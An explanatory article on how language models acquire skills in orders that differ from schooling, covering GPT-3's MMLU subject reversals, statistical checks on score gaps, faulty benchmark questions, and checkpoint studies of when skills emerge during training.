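# The order in which language models acquire capabilities, and how calculators and other tools change their test scores

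## What GPT-3's exam results showed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers compare the models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks take their questions from exams written for people. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored better on college medicine than on elementary mathematics, even though a person who can pass a college course in medicine can nearly always do primary-school arithmetic. Several later models have shown the same pattern.

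This is an order reversal, in which a model scores lower on a subject people learn early than on one they learn late. It is one symptom of an uneven profile, which many writers call "jaggedness", where a model's strengths and weaknesses across tasks do not follow how hard people find them.

### How a model learns and how it answers

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token.

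GPT-3's abilities came from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty slightly, then repeats the process with more text. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, roughly four-fifths of them from web pages and most of the rest from books. Developers usually save copies of a model during training,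 called checkpoints, which researchers can test like finished models.

This training procedure doesn't mark any subject as basic or advanced. A page on kidney disease and a page of sums are both text to continue, and neither is a prerequisite for the other. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression* that the problem a model is trained to solve shapes what it can do afterwards, which is at least a reason not to expect models to learn subjects in the order schools teach them.

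The model uses the same prediction step to answer a question. It gives a probability to every possible next token, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The only record of intermediate work the model can use is the text it has already written, which is why test conditions matter so much. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

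In the direct answer condition, the model must answer with no written working. It answered 27, which is wrong. With a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer and can use them in later steps. It first wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then used the 3 to write that 3 + 6 = 9, which is the right answer.

Tool access lets a model call an outside program, such as a calculator or web search, and use what it returns. Here the model would write a request like "23 − 20 + 6", a calculator would return 9, and the model would copy the 9 into its answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes this technique as "function calling", in which the model generates a structured request, another system runs it, and the result goes back into the model's response. A code interpreter is a more flexible tool that runs whole programs written by the model and returns their output.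 With a calculator or code interpreter, the arithmetic happens outside the model, but the model still has to work out which calculation to request.

### The exam

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law. The test, known as MMLU, has 15,908 questions that students gathered by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Each subject has at least 100 test questions. Every question has four options, so guessing would average 25%. Workers without special training, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5% overall. The paper estimates expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, partly from educated guesses.

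GPT-3 had to answer each question without writing any working. Each prompt opened with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, gave up to five solved examples, set out the new question and ended with "Answer:". The researchers counted the model's choice as whichever token, A, B, C or D, it gave the highest probability. Any calculation therefore had to happen within a single prediction. This matters little for an anatomy question that only requires recalling a fact, but it may greatly reduce accuracy on a word problem with three steps.

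### The scores

GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, while three smaller versions all scored within about a point of chance. GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% on US Foreign Policy to 26% on College Chemistry. It scored 47.4% on College Medicine and 35.0% on College Mathematics, but only 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics, less than five points better than guessing. Nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or technical and involved a lot of mathematics or calculation.

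Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 learns topics in a "pedagogically unusual order". This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because they tested one finished model and so could rank subjects by score but not by when the model learned them. Finding the order in which a model acquires skills requires testing many checkpoints and choosing an emergence threshold, the accuracy at which a skill counts as acquired.

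The level in a subject's name is a poor guide to the work its questions require. One sample from College Mathematics concerns a real 2×2 matrix A and asks which of three statements must be true. The correct one is that the determinant of A² is never negative, which follows immediately from the textbook identity det(A²) = (det A)². The College Medicine sample is about how an X-linked recessive disorder passes through a family. Elementary Mathematics covers word problems, multiplication, remainders and rounding. The two college questions might well be easier for a model that has read widely but can't write out intermediate steps.

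Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had seen the medical questions before. If it had memorised questions word for word, their text should have been unusually predictable to it, and accuracy should have been higher in the subjects with the most predictable questions. Accuracy instead tended to be lower in those subjects (a correlation of −0.56 when the prompt included solved examples). This is evidence against word-for-word memorisation, though GPT-3's training data certainly included a lot of text on the same topics.

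### Where physics fits

College physics is not one of GPT-3's reversals. Hendrycks and colleagues list physics among the calculation-heavy subjects on which the model scored near chance. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first LLaMA models, reports GPT-3 scores of 28.0% on College Physics and 30.0% on Elementary Mathematics. This matches the human order, though the two-point gap may be too small to show any order.

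The physics contrast appears in later models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's Chinchilla scores 46.1% on College Physics and 41.5% on Elementary Mathematics. The two scores of its predecessor, Gopher, differed by less than one percentage point. Meta's largest LLaMA model followed the human order, scoring a point and a half higher on Elementary Mathematics, but a version with further training on instructions scored about three points higher on College Physics. None of the three 2024 models in the table below scored higher on College Physics. Their scores come from *MMLU-SR* (2024), which tests models on a reworded version of MMLU and also reports results on the original. Those models also answered directly. The researchers prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to reply with a letter, and compared the likelihoods of the options for Llama 3.

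| Model | College Medicine | College Mathematics | College Physics | Elementary Mathematics | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 35.0 | 28.0 | 29.9 | Hendrycks and colleagues; physics from *LLaMA* |
| Gopher | 60.1 | 37.0 | 34.3 | 33.6 | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
| Chinchilla | 66.5 | 32.0 | 46.1 | 41.5 | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
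| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 49.0 | 68.6 | 73.5 | *MMLU-SR* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.4 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 92.1 | *MMLU-SR* |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.7 | 51.0 | 55.9 | 60.6 | *MMLU-SR* |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

The medicine reversal has lasted longer than the college mathematics one. It was 17.5 points in GPT-3, larger in Gopher and Chinchilla, and still present in two of the three models from 2024. In the third, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gap clearly runs the other way. The college mathematics reversal was only five points in GPT-3, and from Chinchilla onwards every model in the table scores higher on elementary than on college mathematics. So even in this small set, models don't consistently learn advanced subjects first.

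These models are now old. Stanford HAI reports that by early 2026 the fifteen leading models all scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question. A model's scores are still difficult to interpret when their profile does not look like a person's.

### Knowing that and knowing how

As an explanation, Hendrycks and colleagues speculated that GPT-3 acquires declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) more readily than procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). In their example, GPT-3 correctly stated the order of operations in arithmetic, which American pupils memorise as PEMDAS, but did not apply it. Given the start of a sentence about PEMDAS, it listed parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition, subtraction. Given "(1+1)×2 =", it wrote 3, the result of ignoring the brackets and multiplying first, instead of 4.

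*InvestPhilBench* (2026), a benchmark paper on investment reasoning, traces the distinction to the psychologist John Anderson, whose 1983 theory treats procedures as if-then rules that a learner builds out of facts through practice. The paper draws the strong conclusion that training on text alone cannot supply this practice, because text is a declarative medium.

When Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, it answered 100% of two-digit additions and 80.2% of three-digit additions correctly. They searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so memorization cannot account for the score. GPT-3 had learned some procedure for addition from its training text. But on problems that combined three one-digit numbers with brackets, such as 9×(7+5), its accuracy was only 21.3%.

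Difficulty with procedures cannot fully explain GPT-3's low scores on MMLU. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, GPT-3 also did badly on Moral Scenarios and Professional Law, which involve no calculation.

Later experiments have found the same split outside arithmetic. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, models still failed 40% of the time both when asked to produce an example of it and when asked to edit one. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a study of competition between sellers over location, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in roughly 30% of cases and carried it out in one of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and under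 one test condition it carried out the right strategy as often as it described it.

The size of the split varies a lot with the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a person in a story knows with how well they use that to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark the gap ran from 21 to 72 points. On another it was never more than 8.5 points, and in one case slightly negative. "Declarative before procedural" seems to describe many results reasonably well but to explain any particular one poorly.

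A more mundane explanation for GPT-3's mathematics scores is that the model had no room to work through the sums, and the design of MMLU cannot rule this out. A model that has learned how to do a sum but has no room for the working will pick the wrong letter, just like one that never learned the method. Even the PEMDAS example has this flaw, since GPT-3 had to produce the result straight after the equals sign.

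Mancoridis and colleagues also explain why a human exam can mislead even when the marking is perfect. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. This is enough for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that catch those misunderstandings. They call such a set of questions a keystone, meaning that a person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. But if a model can misunderstand in ways no person does, it can pass the keystone questions and still fail on the rest of the concept. The same problem arises when an exam in one subject is used to judge ability in another. A medical student's exam result is good evidence that the student can divide 30 by 5, but GPT-3's result was not good evidence that it could.

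Anyone who uses scores like these needs to know whether a given gap is real, since five points on a test of a hundred or so questions may be luck. They also need to know whether the cause is a missing skill, too little room for the model to write out its steps, or something peculiar to the questions. The hardest task is predicting whether a model that fails at arithmetic will also fail at the engineering or accounting that depends on it, or whether a calculator would be enough to fix the problem.

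## Checking that a gap between two subjects is real

A gap between two subject scores may come from luck (sampling error), from the kinds of question in each subject, or from faults in the test. A reader can check for all three with only the two scores, the number of questions in each subject, and the questions. Sampling error comes first because it is the quickest to calculate and often makes the other checks unnecessary.

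### Sampling error

A score on 100 questions is an estimate of how a model would do on all the similar questions an examiner might have asked. A different 100 would give a slightly different score, and the standard error (SE) measures how large such differences typically are. For a score p, written as a fraction, on n questions:

SE(p) = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Two subjects share no questions, so their errors are independent and the squares of the errors add:

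SE(p₁ − p₂) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If a model's true scores in two subjects were equal, chance would still produce a gap of two standard errors or more about one time in twenty. Smaller gaps are weak evidence that the true scores differ.

EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a program that runs benchmarks, lists 100 test questions for College Mathematics, 102 for College Physics, 173 for College Medicine and 378 for Elementary Mathematics.

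GPT-3 scored 35.0% on College Mathematics, with a standard error of 4.77 points, and 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics, with a standard error of 2.35 points. The standard error of the difference is √(4.77² + 2.35²), or about 5.3 points. The gap is only 5.1 points, so it could easily be noise. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it as an example of the unusual order in which GPT-3 acquires capabilities, but their test was too small to establish it. For a gap of that size to reach two standard errors, College Mathematics would need about 2,400 questions.

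The evidence for the College Medicine gap is much stronger. The gap is 17.5 points, nearly four times its standard error of about 4.5 points. The table gives the same calculation for GPT-3 and for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A positive gap means the model did better on the college subject. The table uses 27.5% (28 right answers out of 102) for GPT-3's physics score because the 28.0% in *LLaMA* appears to be rounded.

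| Model | College subject compared with Elementary Mathematics | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Medicine | +17.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3 | Mathematics | +5.1 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | Physics | −2.4 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Gopher | Medicine | +26.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Gopher | Mathematics | +3.4 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Gopher | Physics | +0.7 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
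| Chinchilla | Medicine | +25.0 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Chinchilla | Mathematics | −9.5 | 5.3 | −1.8 |
| Chinchilla | Physics | +4.6 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

The physics reversal is within noise in both Gopher and Chinchilla. The physics scores are also less precise than they appear in the table, because 19 of the 102 College Physics questions repeat an earlier one, sometimes with the options in a different order, and repeats add little information. Counting only the 83 distinct questions raises the standard error of Chinchilla's physics gap to about 6.0 points. Repeats are a much smaller problem in MMLU as a whole. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page merges questions with identical text, which reduces the 14,042 test questions to 13,937 distinct ones.

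A striking gap between two subjects is more likely to be due to luck if the pair was picked after seeing the scores. MMLU's 57 subjects form 1,596 pairs, and if every true score were equal, about 80 of those pairs would still differ by two standard errors or more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that Gopher scored 37.0% on College Mathematics and 23.7% on High School Mathematics, reversing the expected order by 2.4 standard errors. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained on the same dataset, had nearly equal scores of 32.0% and 31.9%.

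The evidence for the medicine gap is stronger. Luck would produce a gap as large as GPT-3's in only about one pair in 11,000, and the gaps in Gopher and Chinchilla are even larger. All three models answered the same questions, so their results are not fully independent, but sampling error is not a plausible explanation for any of the three gaps.

### What the questions ask

A gap can be statistically reliable and still have little to do with how advanced the subjects are. College Physics is a good example, and all 102 of its test questions are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. By a simple count, 65 need a calculation and 31 need only a fact or a principle. The other six could fit either group. One of them asks how many electrons an atom has when its first two levels are full.

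One fact question is which constant relates a particle's momentum to its wavelength (Planck's constant). One calculation is to find how much heat an elevator's brakes must absorb to stop a 1,000 kg car that has fallen 100 metres. Many of the calculations require almost no arithmetic if the model knows the rule. For example, doubling the voltage across a resistor quadruples the power it dissipates.

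For Elementary Mathematics, the five solved examples that MMLU supplies for its prompts, which are also on Hugging Face, give an idea of the content:

- One asks for the value of the 5 in 145,826, which only requires knowing about place value.
- One asks which statement is true of the pattern 10, 21, 32, 43, 54. Adding 11 switches between even and odd numbers, so two even numbers never appear side by side.
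- One asks how to find the number of teams when 30 players form teams of five. The arithmetic in all four options is correct, so the model only has to choose division.
- One asks for an expression equal to 5 × 9.
- One asks for 107 × 25.

Only the last clearly needs arithmetic with large numbers. Other questions in the subject are just as mixed. Writing 343 as a power takes a little multiplication, while writing an expression for the money left after x days of spending $150 a day from $2,000 takes none. These questions are far too small a sample to estimate the share of calculation in all 378, but they suggest that Elementary Mathematics may well contain less calculation than College Physics.

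College Medicine is clearly different, since none of its five examples needs a calculation. They cover how glucose enters muscle cells, a false statement about metabolism, the inheritance of a genetic disorder, what raises the pressure of a gas, and a side effect of creatine. So the only reversal well outside sampling error is also the one where the content differs most. College Mathematics is harder to classify. One of its examples needs a differential equation for the salt in a tank, while others follow from a definition. One test question, in a copy that Muqeeth uploaded, is how many solutions eˣ + x − 2 = 0 has between 0 and 1. The left side always increases, and it is negative at 0 and positive at 1, so there is exactly one.

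The three physics subjects in MMLU allow a cleaner comparison. Conceptual Physics and High School Physics both cover mechanics, but Conceptual Physics asks about simple principles, such as why soap bubbles are coloured. The sample question for High School Physics asks for the work, in joules, needed to move one electric charge near another. Chinchilla scored 67.2% on Conceptual Physics and 36.4% on High School Physics, a gap of about six standard errors. It scored 46.1% on College Physics, only 1.5 standard errors above its High School Physics score. The kind of question affected Chinchilla's score much more clearly than the school level did.

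Anyone who suspects a reversal should therefore sort each subject's questions into facts and calculations, then compare the two subjects' scores within each type. If the gap disappears, the subjects were testing different mixes of skills.

### Correcting for guessing

The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. If c is the chance level, 25% on MMLU, its expected score is p = k + (1 − k)c, which rearranges to:

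k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

For GPT-3 this gives 6.5% on Elementary Mathematics, 13.3% on College Mathematics and 29.9% on College Medicine. The correction raises the ratio of its medicine score to its elementary mathematics score from 1.6 to 4.6, though the corrected ratio is uncertain because the 6.5% has a standard error of about three points.

With four options, the correction makes every gap a third larger, but it also makes the standard error a third larger. The ratio in the last column of the table therefore stays the same, and a doubtful gap remains doubtful. The correction is more useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. A score of 40% on MMLU corrects to 20%, while 40% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro corrects to 33%.

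The assumption behind the formula is crude. A model that can always rule out two of four options, but can't choose between the others, will score 50%. The formula then gives a corrected score of one third, though the model knows none of the answers for certain. Models can also be confidently wrong. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-3 was asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain. It chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence, but the answer is 46. A model that makes enough mistakes like this can score below chance, which makes k negative. Gopher's 23.7% on High School Mathematics becomes −1.7% after correction, though a score that close to 25% may just be unlucky guessing.

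### Faulty questions and familiar ones

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions in each of the 57 subjects. Some of the faulty questions are unclear or have garbled options. Others have no correct option, more than one, or the wrong one marked as correct.

These faults are concentrated in certain subjects. The experts found them in 57% of the Virology sample and in more than 20% of the College Chemistry sample. In College Chemistry, the software that extracted the questions sometimes split a long one, turned part of it into option A and dropped option D. College Physics also has faulty questions. One asks for the wavelength at which a body at 300 K radiates most strongly, and the option marked correct in the Hugging Face copy is "10:00 PM". The answer is 10 micrometres,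 which some program apparently converted to a time of day.

Faults like these can hide a reversal of the human order. Gema and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 91% on the sound Virology questions, above the 73.5% it scored on Elementary Mathematics in a separate test. With the faulty questions included, its Virology score was 60%, which made the order look like the human one.

Their before-and-after scores may not be comparable, however. GPT-4's score on Human Sexuality falls from 91% to 43% when they keep only the sound questions. Removing the faulty questions could cause a drop that large only if they made up more than four-fifths of the test, and no subject had close to that share. The "before" scores come from another group's test run, so the drop is more likely due to a difference in how the two groups ran or marked the test.

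Faulty questions alone almost certainly don't explain GPT-3's 17.5-point medicine gap. Gema and colleagues list the subjects where more than 10% of the sampled questions were faulty, and Elementary Mathematics is not one of them. Even if GPT-3 had answered every faulty question in that subject sensibly and received no credit, it would have lost roughly ten points at most. Faulty questions could much more easily explain the five-point gaps.

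A model's training data may also have included the test questions, and if it included more from one subject than another, that alone could create a reversal. Hendrycks and colleagues found no sign of word-for-word memorisation in GPT-3, and note that most of their sources put questions and answers on separate pages. The test has been public since 2020, so there has been more opportunity for it to enter the training data of later models.

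Wrong answer keys can help detect memorisation, because a model that reproduces a wrong answer may well have seen it before. Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones in Professional Law and Formal Logic, and they suggest memorisation as a possible reason. The evidence from law is fairly weak, because a common fault there is that the question doesn't specify that US law applies. A model that answers according to US law will get the marked answer without having memorised it.

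### Where the reversal stands now

The most recent clear cases are from 2024. Llama 3 70B scored 15.1 points higher on College Medicine than on Elementary Mathematics, a gap of 3.7 standard errors. GPT-4o's gap in the same direction was 9.7 points, or 2.7 standard errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 7.7 points higher on Elementary Mathematics, a gap of 2.5 standard errors. All three models answered directly, and written working or a calculator might have changed the result.

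Subject scores for newer models are scarce. FriendliAI's *Kurtis E1.1 Qwen3 4B* page gives some for a small model based on Qwen3, a model family released in 2025. The model scored 57.0% on College Mathematics and 57.8% on College Physics, each with a standard error of about five points, so the two scores are not detectably different. Its 77.9% on Conceptual Physics is 3.6 standard errors above its College Physics score, and one would expect a person to do better on Conceptual Physics too. But a model with about four billion parameters is a poor guide to what the leading models can do.

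The leading models are now largely evaluated on other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, which explains how the company calculates its index of model ability, now lists several well-known tests as "Legacy Evaluations", including MMLU-Pro and two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (from an American invitational competition). Version 5.0 of the index uses nine other tests covering knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Six of them involve tools, and none compares a primary-school subject with a college one.

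New MMLU scores might not show whether the gap is real. If a current model scored 98% on College Medicine and 95% on Elementary Mathematics, the three-point gap would be just under two standard errors, and a few faulty questions could account for all of it.

The medicine reversal was real in GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, and very probably in two of the three 2024 models, at least when they answered directly. The physics reversal was never established in Gopher or Chinchilla, and GPT-3's college mathematics reversal was too small to distinguish from noise. For the leading models of 2025 and 2026, there is no good published evidence that any reversal between school subjects remains, but no direct test has ruled one out.

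## Tracing the order in which skills appear during training

The scores discussed so far come from finished models, so they can't show the order in which a model acquired its skills. Outsiders can trace that order only if the developer publishes checkpoints saved during training, and several developers of small models do. Their models acquire simple skills in broadly similar orders, and they learn school mathematics in roughly the order schools teach it.

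### Measuring an order

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose models with public checkpoints, and pick checkpoints spread across pretraining.
2. Write short tasks with one right answer, including composite tasks that chain simpler ones, so that each composite has known components.
3. Fix an emergence threshold, such as 80% accuracy.
4. For each model, record the first checkpoint at which its accuracy on each task passes the threshold.
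5. Rank the tasks by that checkpoint, and compare the rankings of different models.

The usual measure for the last step is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which depends only on the order of the skills and ignores the time between them. It is 1 when two orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n skills without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

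Here d is the difference between a skill's rank in one model and its rank in the other. The table gives a worked example with five invented skills and two invented models, and the crossing points are in billions of training tokens.

| Skill | Model A passes 80% | Model B passes 80% | Rank in A | Rank in B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 20 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Naming a capital city | 60 | 200 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
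| Adding two-digit numbers | 100 | 120 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-step sums | 180 | 600 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Adding fractions | 300 | 450 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. Model B learns every skill more slowly, but in a similar order. Five skills are too few to prove much, though. Of their 120 possible orders, eight would match Model A's at least this well, so a random order would do so about 7% of the time.

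Real data usually contain ties. Two skills tie when they appear between the same two checkpoints, and researchers often tie all the skills a model never acquires for last place. Tied skills share the average of their ranks, and ρ is then the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.

### How closely models agree

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. The simple tasks include copying a string of letters, turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French, naming a country's capital, and working out whom "she" refers to in a sentence. The composite tasks include turning "run" into "RUNNING", and translating "hola" into English then spelling the result backwards. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

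The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and come from four families: Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, none from later than one trillion tokens into training. They mention nine models in the text, but their main table of correlations includes ten, which gives 45 pairs.

With a threshold of 80%, the correlation between the orders in which two models learned skills averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models first learned to copy, then to do simple operations on strings, find facts in a passage and resolve pronouns. Logic and simple world knowledge came next. Multistep arithmetic, such as adding 3 and 4 and then doubling the result, came late.

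Differences in training data seem to affect the order less than differences in model size. LLM360's Amber was trained mainly on natural language and its Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet their orders correlate at 0.87. OLMo 2 1B agrees more closely with Pythia 1.4B, from another family (0.92), than with OLMo 2 13B (0.72). The average correlation among the six models with at least 7 billion parameters is 0.88, but between those six and the smallest Pythia it is only 0.72. Ties probably contribute to this pattern, because when two small models fail the same tasks, those tasks tie for last place in both orders, which raises the correlation without providing evidence about timing.

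The results for composite tasks are less tidy. In 54 of 76 cases the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. (The paper lists only 38 composite tasks, so the 76 are evidently not all different tasks.)

Even the 54 cases that fit the expected order are weaker evidence than they look. Twelve of the listed composites require the model to spell a word backwards, and accuracy on those mostly stayed at zero throughout training, so they had little chance of emerging before their components. Composites also lag for a purely arithmetical reason. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. The composite will therefore reach 80% accuracy after its components do, even if the model has no trouble chaining them.

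The exceptions may be more informative, because they suggest that a model doesn't always take the steps the researchers had in mind. All three strong exceptions involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks start from a single word, so the simple version may just have been harder.

### What the threshold does to the result

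An absolute threshold, such as 80%, is the same for every model. Liu and colleagues also tried relative thresholds, under which a skill emerges once a model reaches some fraction of its own best score on the task, and agreement between models fell sharply. These comparisons cover nine models, or 36 pairs.

| Definition of emergence | Mean ρ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
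| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Four-fifths of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The researchers' explanation is that a relative threshold can register a skill the model doesn't have. Suppose one model eventually reaches 90% on two-step sums and another never gets above 10%. A threshold of half the best score is 45% for the first model but only 5% for the second. The two-step test has 20 questions, so the weaker model could be counted as having acquired the skill after one lucky answer near the start of training.

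That is a good reason to prefer an absolute threshold, but the high correlations are still hard to interpret, because an absolute threshold combines when a model learns a task with how good it ever gets at it. Most models pass 80% early on easy tasks, and late or never on hard ones. If the same tasks were hard for every model, the models' orders would correlate well even if the timing of their learning had little in common. A relative threshold removes most of the effect of difficulty, and the average correlation is then about 0.5, with a few pairs close to zero.

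The evidence supports the claim that models become competent at simple tasks in a similar order. It is much weaker evidence that they start or finish learning those tasks in a similar order.

Noise in the tests is a smaller worry. Many tasks have 20 or 30 questions, and at a true accuracy of 80% the standard error on 20 questions is about nine percentage points, so a model can easily pass the 80% threshold once by luck. Requiring it to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row makes this less likely, and doing so left the average correlation at 0.79.

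### The order within school mathematics

Unlike the work above, *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to compare the order in which a model learns skills with the order in which a person does. Its test is based on the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum in 41 US states. It covers 44 of the curriculum's "standards", each a specific skill that children should learn in a given grade, from kindergarten to eighth grade.

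For each standard, a program generates problems in symbolic form and a solver computes the answers. GPT-4 then turns each problem into words. To catch mistakes, GPT-4 translates the words back into symbols without seeing the original, and the researchers discard the problem if the new version has a different answer. In a sample they checked by hand, about 98% of the remaining problems were faithful to the original.

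The researchers ran the problems on checkpoints of Pythia 12B, and later of Amber and OLMo 2. The models tended to learn skills from the lower grades first. *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), an article from Ai2, which develops OLMo, describes the models learning simple arithmetic before algebra, although most of their training data was shuffled.

Mishra and colleagues use learning curves to show the match between the order of acquisition and the curriculum, but they don't report a correlation between the two. The 0.91 in their paper is the correlation between models' overall scores on their test and on GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. Their scores for 28 finished models allow a rough calculation by grade.

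| Grade | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 91 | 95 | 92 | 88 | 70 | 57 | 79 | 56 | 46 |

Ranking the grades from highest to lowest average and comparing that ranking with the school order gives Σd² = 12, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 72/720 = 0.90. The averages reflect each grade's difficulty for finished models, not when the models learned it, but the correlation shows that the human order is a good guide to difficulty within school mathematics.

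Sixth grade is the obvious exception. One reason may be that two of its four standards are easier than their grade suggests. The first covers whole-number exponents, which models learn early. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, since there are few small powers like 5² and 2³. The other covers solving equations such as x + p = q. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) reused the test and found that its sixth-grade equation problems had the same structure as third-grade subtraction. One example asks how many grapes a farmer has left after selling 78 of 414.

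Skills within a single grade also develop at different speeds. Among seventh-grade skills, all the models learned to calculate with decimals before fractions. This may be because adding 0.28 and 0.45 looks almost exactly like adding 28 and 45, whereas adding 7/3 and 2/5 first requires a common denominator, or because the models' tokens represent decimals more like whole numbers. Among second-grade skills, models did better at adding as many as four two-digit numbers than at word problems with smaller sums but more complicated wording.

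LittleLearner, a model with 5 billion parameters, departs more clearly from the school order. Li and colleagues trained it on text filtered to what American children meet by the end of fifth grade. It did better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, which children learn first. Faulty questions may partly explain this. When Mishra and colleagues checked their sample by hand, three of the five faulty problems they found belonged to the one-digit division standard.

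Models also don't all acquire skills in the same order. Google's Gemma 7B and Microsoft's phi-2 have nearly the same overall score on the test, 62% and 63%. But Gemma scores 94% on a fourth-grade standard for calculating with multi-digit numbers and 19% on comparing fractions, while phi-2 scores 22% and 90%. If a score of 80% counts as having acquired a skill, each model has acquired one that the other lacks. They must then have acquired these two skills in opposite orders, unless one of them learned a skill and later lost it.

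### Two explanations for an order

Models are trained only to predict the next token, so one explanation for the order is that they first learn the skills that most improve prediction. Eric Michaud and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 as the quantization model. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, a model learns discrete skills, or "quanta", in the order that best reduces its total prediction error.

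How much a skill lowers the average penalty depends on how often it applies and how much it helps when it does. Suppose that learning to copy a repeated name raises the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.9. The penalty on that token falls by about 0.59, from 0.69 to 0.11. If the skill applies to one token in 100, it lowers the average penalty by 0.0059 per token. A rarer skill might lower the penalty by 3.0 each time but apply to only one token in 100,000, for an average reduction of 0.00003. Copying lowers the average penalty roughly 200 times as much, so one would expect the model to learn it far earlier.

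The quantization model also explains why total error falls smoothly even if each skill arrives in a jump. It assumes that the usefulness of skills follows a power law. For example, suppose the k-th most useful skill reduces the error by 1/k². Once a language model has learned the first ten skills, the rest can reduce the error by about 0.095 in total. After the first hundred, that falls to about 0.010. Learning ten times as many skills therefore leaves about a tenth of the error, and the individual jumps are too small to notice in the total. A weakness of the theory is that researchers have to look for the quanta after training, and what they find often doesn't correspond to any skill a person would recognise.

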